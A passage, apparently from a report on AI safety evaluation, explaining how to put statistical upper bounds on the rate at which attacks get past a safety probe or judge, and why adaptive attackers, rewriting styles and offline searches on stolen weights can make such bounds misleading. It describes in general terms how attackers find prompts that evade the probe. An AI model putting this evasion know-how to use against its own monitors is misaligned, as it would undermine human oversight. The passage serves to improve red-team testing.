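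The bound also depends on how many successful attacks the judge detects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If a judge detected only a fifth of successful attacks, the bound on the true success rate would be about 5%. *Catching One in Five* rightly points out that, without independent human data, a reported rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate.

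Attempts in a real test are rarely independent. A tester might try 30 requests ten times each. If each request either always gets past the probe or never does, the 300 attempts count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method called SABER that models how the success rate varies to predict success over many tries from a smaller number, for example 1,000 tries from 100. This prediction is a better measure of what a persistent user can do than the single-try success rate, but it still assumes that the user keeps repeating the same attack.

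Suppose one style of rewriting evades the probe 90% of the time, and the tester's rewriter uses it once in every 200 attempts. If no other style works, the average success rate is 0.45%, and the tester has a 26% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts. The 1% upper bound on the success rate would be correct for that rewriter, but an adaptive attacker who discovers the style will use it every time and succeed on 90% of attempts.

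When the attacker holds the weights, it makes more sense to count searches than prompts, because one search might try a million prompts on the private copy and send only the best few to the service. If ten independent searches all fail, the upper bound on the success rate per search is 26%, and it applies only to searches like the ones the testers ran. Vassilev and colleagues similarly warn that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

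The company should therefore test in two stages. In the first, testers make a fixed set of attempts planned in advance, which gives a valid bound for that kind of attack. In the second, they study the results and change their approach as often as they like within the budget. They then try the best strategy on new requests, because a strategy chosen from many may have succeeded partly by luck on the old ones. The company should report the success rate on the new requests next to the bound from the first stage, along with the hours and queries it took to find the strategy.
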